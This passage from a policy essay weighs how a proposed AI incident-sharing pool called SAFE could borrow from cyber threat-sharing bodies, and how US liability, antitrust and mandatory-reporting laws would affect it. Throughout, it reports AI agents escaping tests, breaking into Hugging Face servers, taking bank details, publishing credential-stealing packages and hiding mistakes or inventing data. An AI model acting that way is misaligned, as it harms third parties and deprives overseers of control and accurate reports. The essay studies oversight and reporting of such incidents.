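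The Cyber Threat Alliance requires members to contribute data. Under its early rules, each member had to submit at least 1,000 new malware samples a day. It later adopted a points system, in which software scores each submission and members must maintain a minimum total. A submission earns more points if it includes context, such as the stage of an attack at which the member saw the indicator. This is a sensible improvement on counting samples, because few of the public indicators that Jin and colleagues examined came with anything a defender could apply directly. But a submission can still earn points without ever helping anyone.

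Minimum contribution rules also keep some organisations out. Bouwman and colleagues observe that bodies such as the Cyber Threat Alliance often require members to contribute data in return for access, and that many organisations don't have enough to qualify. The benefits therefore go mainly to companies that already have good security teams. It is hard to tell whether these rules increase sharing overall, because nobody can observe the same pool without them.

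MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative has a weaker form of reciprocity. When someone submits an incident, MITRE considers their organisation for membership in the group that receives the anonymised data. There is no minimum number of later submissions, so an organisation could apparently submit one report and then only receive data. The initiative covers accidents as well as attacks, which makes it one of the nearest existing equivalents to SAFE.

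MITRE's launch announcement gives no figures for reports, contributors or readers, so the initiative, like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, doesn't show how willing companies are to report AI incidents.

### From threat indicators to agent records

Threat indicators are easy to pool partly because they are short. Thomas and colleagues reduced each record to five details: the service, the address, the date, the amount of traffic and the proportion that was abusive. An agent record, by contrast, can contain thousands of actions and expose the member's own systems.

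Some of the information in an AI incident is still an ordinary indicator, such as the account and server name in the Hugging Face case. The victim has information that the developer needs, just as company B had the address of a site that company A was supposed to remove. The phishing results therefore apply fairly well here. A pool could start with these indicators, without requiring anyone to share a full agent record.

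Moore's finder's fee could work here too. A member that noticed another member's agent on its systems and reported it promptly could earn credit with the pool. Setting a fair amount would be hard, and a company might exaggerate harmless activity to earn more. But the member would be reporting somebody else's failure, which is easier than admitting its own.

The findings are less encouraging about sharing lessons from inside a company, because each recipient has to work out whether its own agents could fail in the same way. The professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed were already short of analysts' time, and reading agent reports would take much more of it. SAFE's reusable tests would help, since a company can run a test without reading the whole report behind it.

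Reports would also be harder to check. VirusTotal can check one website with 84 scanners, but usually only one or two companies have evidence about an agent's behaviour. If SAFE waited for several members to confirm a problem, it would tend to miss new failures, just as the coalition's ten-scanner threshold excluded most of what its volunteers found. SAFE would probably have to accept some uncertain reports and label them as such.

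Requiring companies to report a minimum number of incidents would be a bad idea. A company might have nothing to report because its agents behaved well, because it ran very few of them or because it wasn't watching, and a quota would treat these cases alike. A company could also fill its quota with trivial near misses. The Cyber Threat Alliance, by contrast, can reasonably expect a steady supply from security vendors, because malicious software arrives every day however careful they are.

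VirusTotal's rule would be easier to adapt, because a member can meet it by running a tool, even if it has had no security incidents. For example, SAFE could require each member to run a shared test of whether its test environments can reach the internet, and to submit the result even when nothing is wrong. Careful companies could then contribute as much as careless ones. A member could still fake its result, so SAFE would need to inspect some members, but a test result reveals much less than an agent record.

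SAFE could also use Moore and Clayton's method to find out whether it was working. Suppose several members use the same faulty test environment and one of them reports the fault. SAFE could record when each of the others learned of the fault and when each fixed it. If members who heard early fixed it weeks before those who heard late, that would be reasonable evidence that the reports helped. Each comparison might include only a handful of companies, rather than thousands of phishing sites, so SAFE would need to collect many cases before drawing firm conclusions.

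## Laws and court cases: liability, competition rules and compulsory reporting

If a company files a report with SAFE, a court could later order the company to hand it over. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Either side can also send a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to an outsider such as SAFE. A promise of confidentiality among SAFE's members wouldn't bind a judge. The judge could restrict who read the report, but the other side's lawyers would probably still see it.

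Suppose a customer sues Alder, the invented bookkeeping company, because its agent downloaded her bank details from Birch. Her lawyers would ask for the agent record whether or not SAFE existed. The report to SAFE would also give them an engineer's plain account of what Alder did wrong. Companies often try to keep such accounts secret under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Alder could lose that protection by sharing its lawyers' findings with outsiders such as SAFE.

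Regulators can also demand documents. ASPI (2026), an Australian research institute, reported in its early October news digest that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks. It also reported that Florida's attorney general had cited the Hugging Face break-in when asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. Florida had begun that lawsuit in June, before the break-in.

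It is unsettled whether a developer breaks US hacking law when its agent gets into a stranger's server. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, sees a plausible argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. The institute wants Congress to extend the law to companies that recklessly cause unauthorised access through agents. Under that rule, the date when staff first suspected trouble would matter a great deal, and a SAFE report about an agent that kept probing would probably contain it.

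### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the nearest thing to a safe harbour in US law. It protects companies that voluntarily share threat indicators, or defences against threats, with the federal government or one another. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Act limits liability, gives some protection from antitrust law, restricts how regulators may use the information and exempts it from freedom of information requests.

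The Act protects a company from liability for sharing information, but not for whatever went wrong beforehand. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* describes limits on liability "related to sharing". If Alder's report qualified, nobody could sue Alder for telling SAFE about the stray password, but the customer could still sue over her bank details.

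Some of the protections would also be of little use to SAFE's members. The protections for privilege and against freedom of information requests apply to information that a company gives the federal government, and SAFE would be a private body. A company might therefore be legally safer reporting an incident to the government than to SAFE. The Act also doesn't override contracts, so a developer that had promised a bank never to share the bank's data would still have to keep that promise.

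The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it that autumn. Congress let it lapse again for a few days early in 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) describes the latest extension, which Congress attached to a temporary funding bill.

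The law has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal for reasons unrelated to AI or incident reports. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support one if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

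Supporters have tried to bypass him. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. Richman's (2026) *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a large package that might include the defence bill. Negotiators were still arguing over money for the war with Iran. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that one congressman expected another temporary funding bill to last into March. Earlier temporary funding bills also extended the 2015 Act, so this one may too.

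If the Act lapses again, Congress could restore its protections retroactively, as it did in February, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). But a company that shared information on 12 December would have no guarantee that Congress would do so again.

These lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. That fits the idea that established sharers rely more on habit and trust than on statutes. His observation is weaker evidence about SAFE, because its members would be reporting on themselves.

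### Do its definitions cover agents?

The Act protects a threat indicator only if it meets a definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024). The information must be "necessary to describe or identify" a listed item, such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the actual or potential harm from an incident.

Much of what Alder would want to report fits the list. The password in the test copy counts as a vulnerability, because the definition includes any process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. The agent's use of the password was probably a method of defeating such a control. A description of the stolen bank details also fits, because the list expressly includes descriptions of what someone took.

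The Act seems to protect a carefully chosen extract rather than the full agent record. Much of the full record would be unrelated work and private material not needed to understand the threat, and the Act also requires companies to remove personal details that they know are unrelated to the threat. Somebody therefore has to choose the extract within SAFE's four business days.

A second difficulty is that Congress wrote the Act with attackers in mind. Parts of the list cover only "malicious" activity, and an agent that mistakes a real server for a test target isn't malicious in the ordinary sense. But the broader term "cybersecurity threat" doesn't require malice. It covers any action on a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security or the confidentiality of its data, so it would probably cover what Alder's agent did. It would not cover an agent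 that only invented data or hid its mistakes, though OpenAI has published cases of both.

US law protects companies that voluntarily share information about some near misses, but its main cyber reporting duty does not cover them. The U.S. Code defines an incident to include events that "imminently" endanger a system, and the list of indicators includes potential harm. If Birch's server had rejected the password, Alder could probably still have shared the details under the Act's protection. The 2022 federal law on compulsory cyber incident reporting uses another U.S. Code definition, which excludes events that endanger a system imminently but not actually.

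Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but he would still like Congress to update them, and gave distillation as an example. The reason may be that the Act excludes any action that only violates consumer terms of service. A company that copies a model by sending it millions of questions may have violated only those terms. If so, the warnings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged in April could fall outside the Act, although a court might decide that the accounts involved weren't consumer accounts.

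The House's bill would add a definition of AI, but the definition alone wouldn't settle whether the Act covers a whole agent record. Congress could borrow a better model from medicine. Under a 2005 law, US hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar rule for AI would protect Alder's report to SAFE but leave the original logs available to the customer's lawyers. This seems fairer than full immunity, because the victim could still obtain everything that would have been available to her if Alder had never reported.

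### What competitors may tell one another

US competition law, known as antitrust, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Sharing security information has carried fairly little risk under these rules for years. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They said they would apply the rule of reason, and noted that such information is usually technical and very different from a company's prices, output or business plans. They concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The 2015 Act then added an exemption, but expressly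 excluded price fixing, boycotts and exchanges about future competitive plans.

The agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, in the last weeks of the Biden administration and did not replace them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The institute, which favours free markets, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

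In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF suggested starting with a safe harbour that the agencies created for health care in 1996. It protected surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of the figure. ITIF would extend such protection to other data that are combined, anonymous or old enough.

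SAFE's published totals could meet conditions like these if enough companies reported, but its confidential reports could not, because each would describe a single company's failure within days of it happening. A pool made up only of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would also be one member short of the minimum. However, the 1996 conditions were written for exchanges of prices and costs, which rivals can use to avoid competing. Knowing that a rival's test environment had an open internet connection doesn't help a company raise its prices, so the rule of reason should be enough for that kind of information.

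The risk grows when a technical report contains commercial information. Suppose Elm tells Rowan that its agent escaped during tests of a model due for release in May, then says in its 90-day update that it has postponed the release to July. Rowan is now under less pressure and can delay its own model too. SAFE could avoid this quite easily by leaving release dates, prices and customer names out of its forms, and by having its own staff check each report before any competitor reads it.

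Members would also have to be careful how they acted on a shared finding. If SAFE's analysts noticed that one test supplier kept appearing in reports, each member could decide for itself to stop using that supplier, but if the members agreed to drop it together, the supplier might accuse them of a boycott.

### The dispute over slowing down

An agreement on how fast to develop AI carries much more antitrust risk than an exchange of incident reports, because companies normally compete by releasing better products sooner. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a coordinated pause as the antitrust problem for AI safety "in its sharpest form". It quotes a leading company that expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Even if the reasons were good, rivals would be agreeing to hold back their most profitable products.

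Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" in mid-September 2026. According to *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, he wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies, frontier developers to coordinate on safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate as well. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the developers could coordinate. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly endorsed his call to slow down.

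The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep out newcomers. The worry is reasonable, because four rich companies could agree on a safety standard that a start-up couldn't afford, even if all four sincerely believed in it.

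The executives' endorsements of the same essay may not be enough to break antitrust law, because a plaintiff would normally have to show that their companies had agreed on something. Such a case would also concern the pace of development, so it would be a poor guide to how a court would treat a pool of incident reports. A cautious lawyer might still advise a company to avoid any meeting with all its rivals.

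Some antitrust specialists want clearer rules from the agencies. In *The Prompt*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questions a panel of experts that includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations. When the Chamber asked what new guidelines on collaboration should cover, several experts began by calling for the return of safe harbours. The Chamber has also asked its contributors whether cooperation on AI safety fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer agency guidance.

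Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from running joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so is plainly beneficial. Another article in Lawfare suggests that antitrust agencies could reduce developers' fear of scrutiny without new legislation by confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

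Companies' conduct suggests that the fear of antitrust liability is manageable. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about vulnerabilities and threats since 2025 under their own agreement. Fladgate also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating, without a waiver, a binding contract to test each other's commercial models, in which each would promise not to keep the other's data. Companies can reasonably cite antitrust law to keep release schedules out of SAFE, but not to refuse to report a break-in by an agent.

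### Reports that the law requires

Governments have meanwhile begun to demand incident reports themselves.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |
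| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| Australia's planned rules | In October the government hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year | None reported | The affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the California deadlines, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives those in New York. California's deadlines often don't apply, because SB 53 covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident". The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of them require physical harm. A developer that loses control of a model, for example, has to report it only if someone is killed or injured. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls,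 counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may therefore not have to report that an agent escaped a test and hacked a company.

When an event qualifies, the developer has to report only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. An engineer at another company could learn very little from such a report. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The institute recommends that California list observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack, and require reports whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

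The EU's law has a similar weakness, which its regulators have tried to fix. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property seems relevant to Hugging Face, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks lawmakers probably meant physical property. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but neither document binds a court. The code gives signatories five days to report such a breach.

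The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, but an internal OpenAI model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, two days before the first breach. The institute thinks Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act. If OpenAI had been testing only its internal model, the duty would have been much less certain.

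OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public repository of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It hasn't disclosed whether it reported the Medicare case.

Australia's plan is closer to what SAFE would require, because companies would have to tell the affected organisation as well as the government. The ASPI digest doesn't mention a definition of a reportable incident, and writing one could take a while. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the continuing lack of a settled definition under the compulsory cyber reporting law that Congress passed in 2022.

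### Would compulsory reports replace SAFE?

Companies still have reason to join a voluntary pool when they must report to governments, because compulsory reports under present law are a poor substitute for shared ones. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, but not to other developers whose models might fail in the same way. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests either, as CalMatters (2025) reports. From 2027 the state will publish anonymous annual summaries, but these would come too late to help a developer running the same faulty test environment this week.

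Regulators could pass compulsory reports to a private pool if the law allowed it. The institute wants California to send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability, and the AI Act already lets EU regulators share some information with American ones. Reporting to a government could also make reporting to SAFE less work, since a company can reuse most of what it did to reconstruct the incident. These benefits are still mostly hypothetical, and none of these regulators has announced an arrangement to pass developers' incident reports to a private pool.

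Companies would also like to report only once. SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" in place of its own reporting rules, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Under that wording, a report to a private body such as SAFE wouldn't qualify. If a federal agency adopted SAFE's criteria as guidance, that guidance might qualify, which would give members a strong practical reason to use the criteria.

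Some evidence supports the more pessimistic view that compulsory rules make companies cautious. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident to the EU and not another. A lawyer who has decided that an event falls outside the EU's definition may not want the company to describe the same event to SAFE as a serious breach. The order of deadlines could add to the problem. New York's 72-hour deadline will usually pass before SAFE's deadline of four business days, so the lawyers will have settled on a version of events before anyone writes to SAFE, and they will want the second report to match the first.

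Regulators can reduce this caution. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Institute for Law & AI would go further and have the AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, monitoring them more closely instead of penalizing them. This protection would be weaker than the immunity given to pilots, but the AI Office could offer it without new legislation.

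Companies seem most likely to be cautious when it is unclear whether an event meets a law's definition and they can argue that they have nothing to report. Clear lists of reportable events would help. In the meantime, near misses are the best events to share voluntarily, since most of these laws don't clearly require companies to report them and a regulator is less likely to punish an event that harmed nobody.

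### Governments as hosts

The US government has also tried to encourage companies to cooperate voluntarily. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an AI security playbook that explains what a company should tell the agency about an AI incident or vulnerability and what the agency will do with the information. The agency wrote it after exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system. The playbook relies on the 2015 Act for legal protection, so that protection is subject to the same expiry dates.

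The agency now has less capacity to help. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency has been sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on staff and budget cuts. Companies that get no response when they report an incident have little reason to report the next one.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. It is unclear how far the department has got. An AI-ISAC would overlap with SAFE, but the plan describes threats to infrastructure and contains no request for developers to report their own agents' failures.

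The government has put more visible effort into Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearing house for software flaws. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups warning that the programme is "fundamentally at risk" if the 2015 Act lapses. The groups said the administration itself believes Gold Eagle depends on the Act. They were lobbying for renewal and had reason to exaggerate the danger, but companies would probably hesitate to report unfixed flaws to the government without the Act's protections.

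The most recent attempt is an accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed at the White House in autumn 2026. According to the ASPI digest, it covers internal risk controls and external audits. Trump rejected new federal rules and called the accord "morally binding", and officials were considering a ten-person oversight committee. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang helped gather support, so Meta, which is outside the Open Secure AI Alliance, has worked on common promises with NVIDIA, the alliance's founder. The digest doesn't mention a duty to share incidents. An external auditor might well find incidents, but could warn other developers only if the audited company agreed.
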